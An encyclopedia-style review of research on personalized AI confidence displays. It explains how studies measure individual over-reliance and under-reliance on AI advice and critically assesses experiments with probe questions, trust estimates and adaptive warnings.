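# Personalized AI confidence displays tailored to individual users' reliance habits

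## What a personalized confidence display is meant to correct

Many AI decision aids show a confidence figure beside their advice so that users can judge how much weight the advice deserves. A personalized confidence display adjusts what each user sees based on how they have used the advice so far. The aim is to make users more careful if they accept too much of the advice and more receptive if they reject too much of it.

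An accurate confidence figure can fail to help doctors who accept nearly everything an AI system proposes, or who reject nearly everything. Suppose one doctor of each kind sees the same diagnoses, each marked "70% confident". If the figure is accurate, about 70 in every 100 of these diagnoses are right. The first doctor accepts most of the 30 wrong ones, and the second rejects most of the 70 right ones.

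Model confidence is the probability the AI system assigns to its answer being correct. Displayed confidence is the number or wording shown on the person's screen, which may differ from model confidence. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) defines trust as a person's belief that the AI will help them reach their goals under uncertainty. Reliance is what the person then does with the AI's advice.

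How much people trust a system often differs from how much they rely on it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may have a low opinion of a system and still have to rely on it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap in *Do as AI say*, a study of 138 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists rated diagnostic advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, but the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses. Reliance is therefore better measured by observing what people do than by asking how much they trust a system.

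### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

To know whether advice changed someone's mind, a researcher has to know what the person thought beforehand. In most experiments, participants make a first decision, see the advice, and then make a final decision; 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this design. When the first decision and the advice differ, there are four possible outcomes.

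| | Person accepts the advice | Person keeps their own decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

The scheme comes from Schemmer and colleagues. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) also uses it, but excludes cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. If a doctor writes down bronchitis and the AI then proposes bronchitis, the final diagnosis would have been the same had the doctor never looked at the screen, so nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the AI.

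This rule reduces the evidence about any one person. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, each doctor diagnosed 30 patients. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own, and the AI about 71%. If their errors were independent, a typical doctor would disagree with the AI on thirteen or fourteen patients, and the AI would be right on only five or six of those. An estimate of that doctor's under-reliance would be based on just those decisions.

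Researchers measure over-reliance differently, so rates from different papers are often not comparable. Ten of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review follow an older convention, which counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had chosen that answer unaided. Definitions also differ for questions with more than two options, where the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Schemmer's scheme counts a switch to a wrong answer as over-reliance only if the person's first answer was correct, while Srinivasan and Thomason count every switch to a wrong answer.

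### Why one accurate figure does not suit everyone

Srinivasan and Thomason tested the situation of the two doctors fairly directly. They simulated a perfectly calibrated AI by drawing a confidence between 50% and 95% for each patient, then making the diagnosis correct with that probability. Twenty doctors, recruited online, saw each diagnosis and its confidence. After each patient, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of ten. They accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

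The same pattern held for laypeople answering science questions. Across the three versions of the experiment, the correlation between trust and the rate of switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations look stronger than they would for individual choices because they use the average for each trust level. The researchers also measured trust rather than assigning it, so a doctor who found the cases hard might have trusted the AI more and accepted more of its mistakes without one causing the other. Each person's trust also changed from case to case, so the correlations reflect differences within people as well as between them.

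One explanation is that people do not take a confidence figure at face value. In the experiment behind *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly predicted whether an AI's answer was correct from its reported confidence alone. The paper models each person with two parameters. Baseline trust shifts their reading of the figure up or down by a constant amount, and confidence sensitivity is how strongly their reading follows the figure. A doctor with low baseline trust might treat 70% as 50%, while one with low sensitivity might treat 60% and 90% as much the same. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) adds that many people struggle to interpret probabilities at all, and suggests this as one reason why showing the AI's confidence was not enough to calibrate their trust. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), an earlier experiment found that a confidence figure helped calibrate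 trust but was not enough to improve the decisions that people and AI made together.

People also weigh the advice against their own certainty. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence from one to five before seeing the AI's answer. Each additional point of confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with their own. The analysis was exploratory and the sample was small, but the direction is what one would expect. It means that an overconfident person and an underconfident one will treat the same advice differently.

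Some of that difference is justified. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI is right with probability *a*, the doctor is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*h*].

When the AI is 70% likely to be right, a doctor who is right 55% of the time should usually accept its advice, because the AI is right in about 66% of their disagreements. A doctor who is right 85% of the time should usually keep their own answer, because the AI is then right in only about 29% of disagreements. A doctor who rejects most conflicting advice may therefore be under-relying on the AI or may simply be good at the job, and a system needs some estimate of the doctor's own accuracy to distinguish the two. *Who Should I Trust* models how likely the person is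 to be correct and has the system compare that probability with the AI's.

It is hard to establish how much people differ in their reliance on AI once ability is set aside. Gaube and colleagues gave each physician eight X-rays, two of them with wrong advice. In those two cases, about 28% of the radiologists made the wrong diagnosis both times and about 28% made the right one both times. Among 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, the shares were 42% and 17%. Gaube and colleagues interpret this as wide individual variation, but two cases per person are too few to support that conclusion. If every radiologist had the same even chance of following each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would be wrong twice and a quarter right twice by luck alone. The same calculation for the other physicians, with a 62% chance of error, gives 39% and 14%. The physicians also saw the advice together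 with the X-ray and recorded no first decision, so some of the wrong diagnoses may have been their own. The advice also came without a confidence figure. None of the personal characteristics measured significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice, so a designer has little choice but to observe each person at work.

### The loop and what it can adjust

A system that tailors its display to the individual runs through four steps.

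1. It observes the person's choices, above all where the person and the AI first disagreed.
2. It estimates the person's tendency to over-rely or under-rely. The stored estimate is the person's reliance profile.
3. It adjusts the display for the next decision.
4. It observes the next choices, made under the new display, and revises the estimate.

The last step is needed because the adjustment changes the behavior the system is trying to measure. A doctor who becomes cautious after several warnings no longer fits the profile that triggered them. Srinivasan and Thomason raise this objection to methods that assume a person's response to a given kind of support is stable over time.

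In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025), Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues built an image-labeling system in which a classifier asked its human partner for help whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, initially 50%. The threshold dropped by five points if the classifier asked and the person did not help, and rose by five if the person stepped in unasked. This rule adapts to whatever the person already does. Someone who never steps in receives fewer requests, but may be relying too much on the classifier and need them. A system meant to correct reliance has to compare the person's behavior with the AI's actual chance of being right. The experiments, which had eight participants per round, compared two ways of computing the classifier's confidence. They did not compare an adaptive display with a fixed one, so the reported rise in trust of about 40% is not evidence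 for tailoring.

The adjustment in the third step can fall on the cues, the assistance or the number.

A cue is anything shown beside the advice to change how carefully the person weighs it, such as an explanation, a warning or a forced pause. The accepting doctor might have to read a reason why the diagnosis could be wrong, while the diagnosis and the 70% stay the same. A change of assistance alters what help the person gets and when. The system might hold back its diagnosis until the doctor has committed to one, or offer no diagnosis on cases the doctor handles well. A change to the number alters the displayed confidence. The accepting doctor might see 60% and the rejecting doctor 80% while the model confidence remains 70%, which raises a question of honesty. A display is tailored if any of these depends on an estimate of the individual's reliance.

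Most of the experimental evidence concerns cues and assistance. Experiments that alter the confidence figure separately for each person are much rarer, and evidence that a well-timed explanation helps is not evidence that an altered percentage would. The two approaches can be hard to distinguish in practice. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) describes a system that predicts the person's reliance to decide whether to show the AI's confidence rate. The system uses the rate as a cue and never alters it.

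Changing the number doesn't make a display personal either. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) replaces the standard formula that turns a raw AI output into a percentage with a function optimized against a model of human behavior, but the same function can serve every user. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* reports better decisions after adding a layer based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people distort probabilities and weigh gains against losses, to a calibrated model.

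The right adjustment depends on the task as well as the person. When Cohen and colleagues compared forms of support on visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probabilities did best, with 60.5% correct, though not significantly better than people who saw other kinds of support or just the AI's answer. On questions from the American law-school admission test, people who saw written AI explanations got 72.5% correct, compared with only 47.0% for those who saw probabilities. A system that had learned from the puzzles to show someone probabilities would have served the same person badly on the legal reasoning questions.

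### Origins

Research on confidence displays that update during use began with displays that were the same for everyone. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, addressed the problem that operators usually knew only a system's overall reliability, which gave them little help in deciding whether to follow it in a particular case. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated landing approaches with a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. One group knew the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw continual updates of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, were more willing to reverse an initial response that was not working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

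From about 2020, systems began to respond to the user's own behavior. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, presented a cue only after a user's choices had indicated over-reliance. Fukuchi and Yamada give two reasons for moving away from constant display: too many cues annoy people, and people pay less attention to information that is always on the screen. Their system tries to act before the user makes a mistake. It predicts how likely the user is to hand the current task to the AI, with and without the confidence figure on screen, and compares both predictions with the AI's real chance of success.

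## Estimating how much one person over-relies or under-relies

Three rates describe how a person uses AI advice. Each counts only the decisions where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

- Switch rate: *S* = switches to the AI's answer ÷ all disagreements
- Over-reliance rate: *O* = switches to the AI's answer when it was wrong ÷ disagreements where the AI was wrong
- Under-reliance rate: *U* = refusals to switch when the AI was right ÷ disagreements where the AI was right

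Srinivasan and Thomason calculate these fractions for groups of decisions, but they work equally well for one person. Suppose a doctor disagrees with the AI on 20 patients, and the AI is right about 12 of them. The doctor switches to the AI's answer on 9 of those 12 and on 2 of the other 8. The switch rate is 11/20, or 55%. The over-reliance rate is 2/8 and the under-reliance rate is 3/12, so both are 25%.

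A system can always calculate the switch rate, because it needs only the person's choices. The other two rates require knowing which advice was wrong. If *w* is the share of disagreements where the AI was wrong, then

*S* = *wO* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *U*).

Many combinations of *O* and *U* give the same *S*. If the AI is wrong in half of the disagreements and the doctor switches in half of them, the doctor may have accepted all the right advice and none of the wrong advice, or the reverse. Only an extreme switch rate narrows the possible values of *O* and *U*. With the same AI, a doctor who switches 90% of the time must be accepting at least 80% of the wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments, eight of which report how often people switched, and likewise argue that readers cannot tell from this figure whether the switching was appropriate.

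Even when the right answers are known, one person's record gives only a rough estimate of over-reliance. If 10 of 50 recommendations are wrong and the person accepts 5 of those 10, the observed rate of over-reliance is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 24% to 76%. The person might usually reject wrong advice or usually accept it. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either side takes about 95 wrong recommendations, which means nearly 500 recommendations in all at this 20% error rate. If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, it takes about 1,900.

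Srinivasan and Thomason ran into this limit when they calculated each person's rates. They kept only people with at least three decisions of the relevant kind. For moments of high or low trust, most experimental conditions then had fewer than ten of their original 20 or 30 people left.

Outside a study, the system usually cannot identify which of its advice was wrong, because it would have corrected any errors it could detect. If a calibrated AI gives 50 answers at 80% confidence, about ten will be wrong, but the confidence scores do not show which ten. In medicine, the true diagnosis may emerge weeks later or never. Designers therefore have to create cases with known answers or find a substitute for the over-reliance and under-reliance rates they cannot measure.

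### Probe questions

A probe question has an answer the designer already knows. The system deliberately shows wrong advice on it and records whether the person accepts it. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 147 people recruited online, who played doctors treating fictional aliens. Each alien came with symptoms and logical rules linking symptoms to medicines. Participants had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could, with a suggested limit of one minute each. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. It gave a short reason but no confidence figure, so the experiment did not test confidence displays.

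During the first ten minutes, every fourth question was a probe, starting with the third. Participants did not know which questions were probes. Some people got easy probes and others got hard ones, and the wrong advice appeared either before they answered or after their first answer.

To check the probes against a fuller measure of each person's behavior, the researchers calculated the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that the person's final answers matched during the first half of the session. They split the participants at the median and called the upper half over-reliers and the lower half not-over-reliers. This measure is looser than *O* because it also counts matches where the person would have chosen the same medicine unaided. Swaroop and colleagues consider such matches unlikely because each question offered several medicines.

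Two probes, which took about six minutes to reach, were enough to put 92% of people in the correct half. Adding response time, overall agreement with the AI and personality scores did not improve this result. Easy probes worked better than hard ones (p = 0.015). The researchers had expected this because almost anyone may rely on the AI for a hard question, but accepting an obviously wrong answer to an easy one suggests the person did not check. They had also expected probes to work better when the advice came first, but found no significant difference.

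The 92% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The paper's introduction describes the probes as predicting over-reliance on later questions, but its methods section defines the target as the person's rate in the first half, which seems to include the probes. At the pace the paper reports, a participant would answer about 14 questions in ten minutes and see perhaps six or seven wrong or second-best recommendations. Two of those would be the probes used to make the prediction, so the prediction and the target would agree to some extent automatically.

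The 92% figure also appears to come from the best of the four probe types, an easy question with the advice shown after a first answer. If the 147 people were split evenly across the types, only about 37 would have seen this one. About 34 of them would have been sorted correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 97%.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same alien task, provides better evidence that early behavior predicts later behavior. In its larger experiment, with 316 participants, being an over-relier in the first ten minutes predicted being one in the last ten, with or without an on-screen timer. In a smaller experiment that alternated five-minute shifts with and without a timer, behavior in the first shift predicted behavior in the other three only when the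 first shift was timed. The result for people whose first shift was untimed (p = 0.64) came from only 41 participants. A profile learned without time pressure may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same person behaves under time pressure, even within half an hour.

Two probes also have only three possible results, because the person can accept neither, one or both. Someone who accepts wrong advice 30% of the time has a 51% chance of accepting at least one of the two, and someone who accepts it 70% of the time has the same chance of rejecting at least one. Two probes can therefore sort people reliably only if most people are close to one extreme or the other. That may be true of the alien task, since many participants in pilot studies for the earlier experiments said they either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily.

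### Showing people wrong advice on purpose

One objection to probes is that they mislead the people they test. A doctor who accepts a planted diagnosis might treat a real patient for the wrong disease. Even if someone catches the error in time, the doctor has a reason to doubt everything else the system shows.

Designers can avoid the danger to patients by using closed cases with known outcomes. They need such cases anyway, since scoring a probe requires the right answer, and they can use the AI's actual mistakes as the wrong advice. But Swaroop and colleagues point out that doctors will know whether a patient is fake. A doctor who knows that nobody will be harmed may check less carefully than usual, or more carefully if the exercise feels like an exam.

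An employer could partly address the complaint about deception by telling staff in advance that some advice will be wrong on purpose, getting their agreement, and revealing each probe once they have answered. But the warning may change how people behave. Experimenters have long used similar "catch trials" to keep people alert, and Swaroop and colleagues mention airport baggage screening as a realistic setting for them. They wanted their own probes to measure over-reliance rather than improve vigilance, but a person who knows about the probes may well become more vigilant. The system would then record less over-reliance than the person would show without the warning.

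Probes also make the AI less reliable. If an AI is wrong on 20% of ordinary questions and every fourth question becomes a probe, the person sees wrong advice 40% of the time. Anyone who learns the right answers afterward has good reason to trust the AI less. Early errors may be especially damaging. In the 2024 study, Swaroop and colleagues made the AI's first two recommendations the best ones because previous work had found that early mistakes can bias people against an AI. Using fewer probes limits the loss of trust but makes the estimate slower.

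Hunter and colleagues proposed a closely related method, "reliance drills", in 2024. According to Swaroop and colleagues, the drills also test whether a person has become over-reliant, and the proposal sets out a framework for running them and broad ideas for using the results to improve how people and AI work together. Swaroop and colleagues see their own contribution as trying the technique on real users and then changing the assistance each person receives. Checking a group and tailoring a display to one person need different amounts of evidence. A hospital can pool everyone's answers to find out whether its staff as a whole have stopped checking, but a tailored display has to be based on a handful of answers from each person.

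Probes of this kind measure only over-reliance. To measure under-reliance, the system would have to show correct advice on a case with a known answer, after the person had first answered it wrongly, and record whether they rejected the advice. This test would be easier to defend because it misleads nobody. But it would provide very little evidence about experts, because it yields nothing when the person answers correctly unaided. Researchers have also studied under-reliance less. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported an over-reliance rate and eight reported an under-reliance rate.

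### Asking people how much they trust the AI

Asking people to rate their trust avoids the need to plant errors. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, trust ratings correlated with switching at 0.80 to 0.95, with under-reliance at −0.90 to −0.74, and with over-reliance at only 0.50 to 0.78. The weaker correlation with over-reliance makes sense, because a trusting person accepts more advice of every kind, and a trust rating doesn't measure how well that person tells good advice from bad.

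The researchers pooled the decisions that followed each trust rating, whoever had given it, so these correlations don't describe individuals. The doctors' acceptance rates for wrong diagnoses, 26% at high trust and 8% at lower trust, also mix decisions from different people. Such data can show how people tend to behave after reporting high trust, but not that one person's 9 means the same as another's. A doctor who never gives more than 6 out of 10 might still accept most of the wrong advice, and a system that checked only for high ratings would not detect this.

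High trust can also be deserved. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may matter less when the AI is much more accurate than the person, and they suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual ability to help.

Asking people to report their trust seems to do little harm. In a check on the science questions, people who were asked switched in 48.6% of disagreements, compared with 49.9% for people who were never asked. Over-reliance rates were 34.8% for those asked and 37.2% for those not asked. But answering after every case would be tedious at work, so Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust without asking.

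### Inferring trust from past interactions

The simplest of their methods to write down keeps a running score, *τ*, between −1 and 1. It starts at zero and changes after each case according to

*τ*ₜ = *r*(2*a*ₜ − 1) + (1 − *r*)*τ*ₜ₋₁,

where *a*ₜ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The bracket turns this into +1 or −1, and *r* sets how much the latest case counts compared with everything before it. With *r* = 0.2, two correct answers raise the score to 0.20 and then 0.36, and a mistake on the third case brings it down to about 0.09. A second version multiplies the new term by the AI's confidence, so that a mistake made at 90% costs more than one made at 55%.

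The other three methods were the AI's accuracy over its last five answers, the difference between the AI's accuracy and the person's own accuracy so far, and a linear regression trained to predict how trust changes after each case. Srinivasan and Thomason used 45 sessions to set up the methods and 30 new sessions, with 900 cases, to test them against the ratings people gave. They also measured how well each method detected moments of high and low trust with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of such moments detected. A perfect score is 1.

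| Method | Correlation with reported trust (new sessions) | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy over the last five cases | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| AI's accuracy minus the person's | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Running score | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Running score weighted by confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Linear regression | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

No method had an F1 score above 0.5. A detector with that score might miss half of the moments of high trust, and half of the moments it flags might be false positives, so a display that relied on it would often act at the wrong time. The regression had the best correlation but was among the worst at detecting high trust, which is when over-reliance is most likely.

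The formulas help explain the poor results. The running score uses no information about the person, so two doctors who see the same sequence of right and wrong advice get the same score, even if one accepts all of it and the other none. The same is true of the confidence-weighted version and the five-case average. All three estimate how trustworthy the AI has recently looked to an average user, not how much a particular user trusts it. The comparison of accuracies uses the person's answers, but it correlated least with reported trust.

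All four of these simple methods also require knowing whether the AI was right. The experiment revealed the answer after every case, which Srinivasan and Thomason say does not happen in most real settings. Without that feedback, people may still revise their trust based on how sure they are of their own answers, and these formulas would not capture that change.

### Personality and background

A questionnaire completed before the first case would avoid both the wait and the missing answers, but a trait that consistently predicts reliance is hard to find. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, over-reliers scored lower on need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking (p = 0.038), and on openness (p = 0.020). The researchers tested six traits, so one or two p-values that low could easily arise by chance.

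Neither result was significant in their second experiment, which had 526 participants, although over-reliers still tended to score lower on need for cognition (p = 0.13). Over-reliers now scored higher on agreeableness (p = 0.022), which had not been significant before. Neuroticism was also significant, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction, with higher neuroticism in a heading and lower neuroticism in the text. In the 2024 study, need for cognition and neuroticism had shown only weak, non-significant relationships.

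Some of this inconsistency may come from the measurements. The first experiment identified over-reliers from their behavior over ten minutes, while the second used only two probes. The questionnaires were also very short, with four questions on need for cognition and ten covering all five broad personality traits. The most promising result in the second experiment was that over-reliers scored lower on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider opposing views (p < 0.001). The first experiment did not measure this trait, so the result still needs replication.

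Experience with AI was no better a predictor. On the science questions, over-reliance among Srinivasan and Thomason's participants was between 27% and 30%, regardless of how often they used AI.

In the first experiment, over-reliers later reported less effort, less pressure and less choice about taking part than other participants did. These answers come too late to set up a display, but they suggest that the probes may be detecting low motivation. Someone who wants to finish quickly will accept planted errors without particularly trusting the AI, and might behave quite differently in work they care about.

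### What a split into two groups hides

A median split always labels half of the people over-reliers, however often they accept wrong advice. Someone who accepts 20% of the wrong advice might get the label in a careful group, while someone who accepts 60% might avoid it in a careless one. A system that takes its dividing line from one group of users may therefore misjudge a group with different habits. The split also gives opposite labels to people just either side of the median, who behave almost identically, and gives someone slightly above the median the same label as someone who accepts all the wrong advice.

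The lower half also mixes people who check the AI's advice with people who ignore it. The alien task gives some evidence on this, because a second-best medicine passes a quick check and a wrong one fails. In the second half of the first experiment, not-over-reliers accepted about 58% of the second-best recommendations and 22% of the wrong ones. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that these participants typically checked the AI's answer but didn't look for a better one. Someone who ignored the AI would rarely match either kind of bad recommendation. That person would also be labeled a not-over-relier, despite rejecting good advice too, because the split has no category for under-reliance.

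A graded estimate would keep more of the information. The system could start with the average rate for similar users and move toward the person's own rate as it collects more answers. Suppose the average is 40% and the designer gives it the weight of four observations. If a person accepts the first two probes, the estimate becomes (4 × 0.4 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2), or 60%, instead of the 100% calculated from those two answers alone. The system could also wait for a clearer result before changing anything.

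When a system sorts people into only two groups, anyone it mislabels gets the policy meant for the other group. Under Swaroop and colleagues' policies, over-reliers see advice immediately when the AI is certain and get none when it is uncertain, while not-over-reliers get advice on every question, usually before they answer. A careful person mislabeled as an over-relier therefore loses advice on questions where the AI is uncertain, even though a wrong suggestion can still save time for someone who checks it. An over-relier mislabeled as careful still sees the uncertain advice and probably still accepts it.

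The first experiment imitated such mistakes by giving some participants the other group's policy for the second half of the session. Over-reliers scored 4 percentage points above the AI's own accuracy with their own policy and 2 points above it with the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59). They also took about 36 seconds per question with the wrong policy and 27 with the right one (p = 0.07). Not-over-reliers scored 3 points above the AI with their own policy and the same as the AI with the other, again with no significant difference between the policies. Swaroop and colleagues say this comparison had too few participants to be conclusive, and they designed their second experiment to test it properly.

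## Changing explanations, warnings and pauses around the confidence figure

The simplest way to adjust cues is a fixed rule that adds a warning, an explanation or a pause beside the advice when the estimate of a user's reliance crosses a threshold. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a related method in which explanations cover the alternatives when the AI's confidence is low and only the top answer when it is high. This method is not tailored to individual users, because two doctors looking at the same patient would see the same screen.

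### Warnings triggered by a person's choices

Okamura and Yamada studied people who decide, task by task, whether to do the work themselves or hand it to an AI. Let *a* be the AI's chance of success and *h* the person's chance. The person has their own estimates of these, *â* and *ĥ*, which may be wrong. Okamura and Yamada's "trust equations" define two kinds of mistake:

- Over-trust: *â* > *ĥ* and *h* > *a*
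- Under-trust: *â* < *ĥ* and *h* < *a*

Over-trust means believing the AI is the better choice for a task when the person would do it better. It differs slightly from over-reliance because a belief can be over-trust even if the AI happens to get the task right.

The system can't observe *â* and *ĥ*, but it can infer which is larger from the person's choice. Someone who hands over a task presumably expects the AI to do it better. The system must also estimate the actual success rates, *h* and *a*, to determine which is larger. One bad choice is weak evidence, so the system uses the last three choices. It shows a cue if the person hands over the current task when they would do better themselves, and did the same on at least one of the previous two tasks.

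To test the rule, Okamura and Yamada had people fly a simulated drone along a road and look for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone inspect the road automatically or examined a photograph themselves. Automatic inspection was 90% reliable for the first six checkpoints and 50% reliable after a thunderstorm began. Participants who examined the photographs themselves during the storm were correct about 86% of the time. An indicator on the screen always showed the current reliability of automatic inspection, but participants never learned the correct answers.

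One group had only this indicator. Four others also received a cue when the system detected over-trust: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a text balloon reading "This choice might not be a good idea." The cue came just after the person chose automatic inspection, so it could influence only later choices.

| Group | People | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Accuracy, storm |
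|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator only | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Text balloon | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The constantly visible indicator did little to correct over-reliance. The increase from 15% to 22% was not significant, even though participants could see the road darken, hear the thunder and read the lower reliability. Okamura and Yamada suggest that people noticed the change but didn't work out what it meant for their choices, though they might have with more time. This result conflicts with McGuirl and Sarter's study, in which pilots benefited from continual updates of an aid's confidence.

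The text balloon was the only cue that produced significantly more manual inspections than the indicator alone. Okamura and Yamada attribute this to its wording, because it was the only cue that mentioned the person's choice. By the last checkpoint they analyzed, the balloon appeared for only 7% of its group, while the other cues still appeared for at least half of theirs.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups (p = 0.18), but the text-balloon group became significantly better than the indicator-only group at distinguishing potholes from undamaged road. Its 12-point lead in accuracy is also about what the extra manual inspections should produce. Doing 63% of inspections by hand at 86% accuracy and leaving the rest to a drone at 50% gives about 73% accuracy overall, while doing 22% by hand gives about 58%. The balloon therefore probably helped, but the groups may have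 been too small to confirm it. The analysis is also limited to 116 of the 194 people who joined, because the other 78 flew off course and ran out of time.

The system treated everyone as better than the drone during the storm without measuring individual ability, so someone who was bad at spotting potholes would have received the same warning as everyone else. The indicator-only group left 78% of the storm inspections to the drone, which suggests that a warning shown to everybody when the storm began would mostly have reached people who were relying on the drone too much. No group received that simpler warning, so the experiment cannot show whether tracking individual choices added any benefit.

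People may also hand over a task for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the simulator, automatic inspection was faster than manual inspection, and a driver might let the car steer to do something else. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying *h* by a factor that reflects how much the person wants to do the task themselves. A factor below 1 would mean fewer warnings for someone who has good reason to hand the task over.

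Their first experiment tested only over-trust. *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, Okamura's 2020 doctoral dissertation, tested both over-trust and under-trust, using the text balloon with 70 new participants. The weather changed every eight checkpoints. Among people who started in good weather, the manual inspection rate of those who could receive the balloon rose from 19% to 50% when the storm came, then fell to 22% when it cleared. For those who could not receive it, the rates over the same three periods were 23%, 28% and 26%.

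The evidence on under-trust comes from people who started in the storm and then had to notice that the drone had become reliable. Manual inspections fell from 45% to 22% with the balloon and from 46% to 32% without it. Only the drop with the balloon was statistically significant, but Okamura tested each group separately and did not test whether the two drops differed. With 14 people in one group and 21 in the other, the nine-point difference between the drops could easily be due to chance.

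In a third experiment, Okamura adapted the method to continuous steering. The system treated a person as relying on the autopilot if they had used it for more than half of the previous 12 seconds. Its warning was indirect because Okamura wanted people to reconsider their decision instead of blindly obeying the cue. He reports that the method also worked in this experiment, which had 32 participants.

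### Predicting whether a cue will help

Okamura and Yamada's system waits until someone has made at least two bad choices. Fukuchi and Yamada's Predictive Reliance Calibrator, or Pred-RC, can act before then. Let *r*₁ be the predicted probability that the person hands over the task if the cue appears, *r*₀ the same probability if it does not, and *a* the AI's chance of success. Pred-RC calculates two gaps:

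- Gap with the cue: *G*₁ = |*r*₁ − *a*|
- Gap without the cue: *G*₀ = |*r*₀ − *a*|

Pred-RC shows the cue if *G*₀ − *G*₁ is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of zero, it leaves out only the cues it predicts will not help. It shows fewer cues as the threshold rises.

On one participant's sixth task, for example, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. Pred-RC predicted a 65.7% chance that the person would use the AI if the cue appeared and a 34.9% chance if it did not. These predictions were 19.7 and 50.5 percentage points below the AI's chance of success. Pred-RC showed the cue, which gave the smaller gap. The person chose the AI, and the AI got the task right.

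The cue was the AI's confidence rate, a raw score rather than a calibrated probability. In the example above, the person saw 0.63 even though the system's calibrated estimate was 85.4%. Fukuchi and Yamada used the raw score because it guided people better in a pilot experiment, where the calibrated estimates were mostly close to 0% or 100%. Everyone saw the same kind of score, so the tailoring affected only when it appeared.

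Participants in the main experiment worked through 60 images of distorted characters, like those websites use to block automated programs. They decided whether to read each image themselves or give it to the AI, whose answer they could not edit. The AI was right half the time overall, but it was much better at some styles of image than others.

Fukuchi and Yamada first collected data from 151 people, who saw the confidence rate at random, on anywhere from none to all of the images. They then trained a neural network on this data to predict a person's next choice from the images, cues and choices so far. At the best point in its training, the network correctly predicted 81.6% of the choices made by people whose data it had not trained on.

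Another 52 people then used Pred-RC. Fukuchi and Yamada used an F-score to measure how well people's choices matched the AI's successes. As cues became rarer, the score fell when they appeared at random times but stayed about the same with Pred-RC (p = 0.007 for the difference between the two patterns). Pred-RC therefore reduced the number of cues with little loss in the quality of people's choices, but the experiment did not show that people chose better with it than with a constant display. The random-timing data came from the earlier group, so some of the difference may reflect who took part.

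In one case, Pred-RC failed to predict the behavior of a participant whose experience with the AI differed from most people's. The participant gave the first three images to the AI, saw it get all of them wrong, and did the next two alone. On the fifth image, Pred-RC still predicted about a 96% chance that the participant would use the AI, with or without a cue, so it showed no cue. The participant did the image alone, although the AI would have been right. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the network relied too much on the image's blue background. The AI was usually good at blue images, and most people noticed this, but this participant had just seen it fail repeatedly.

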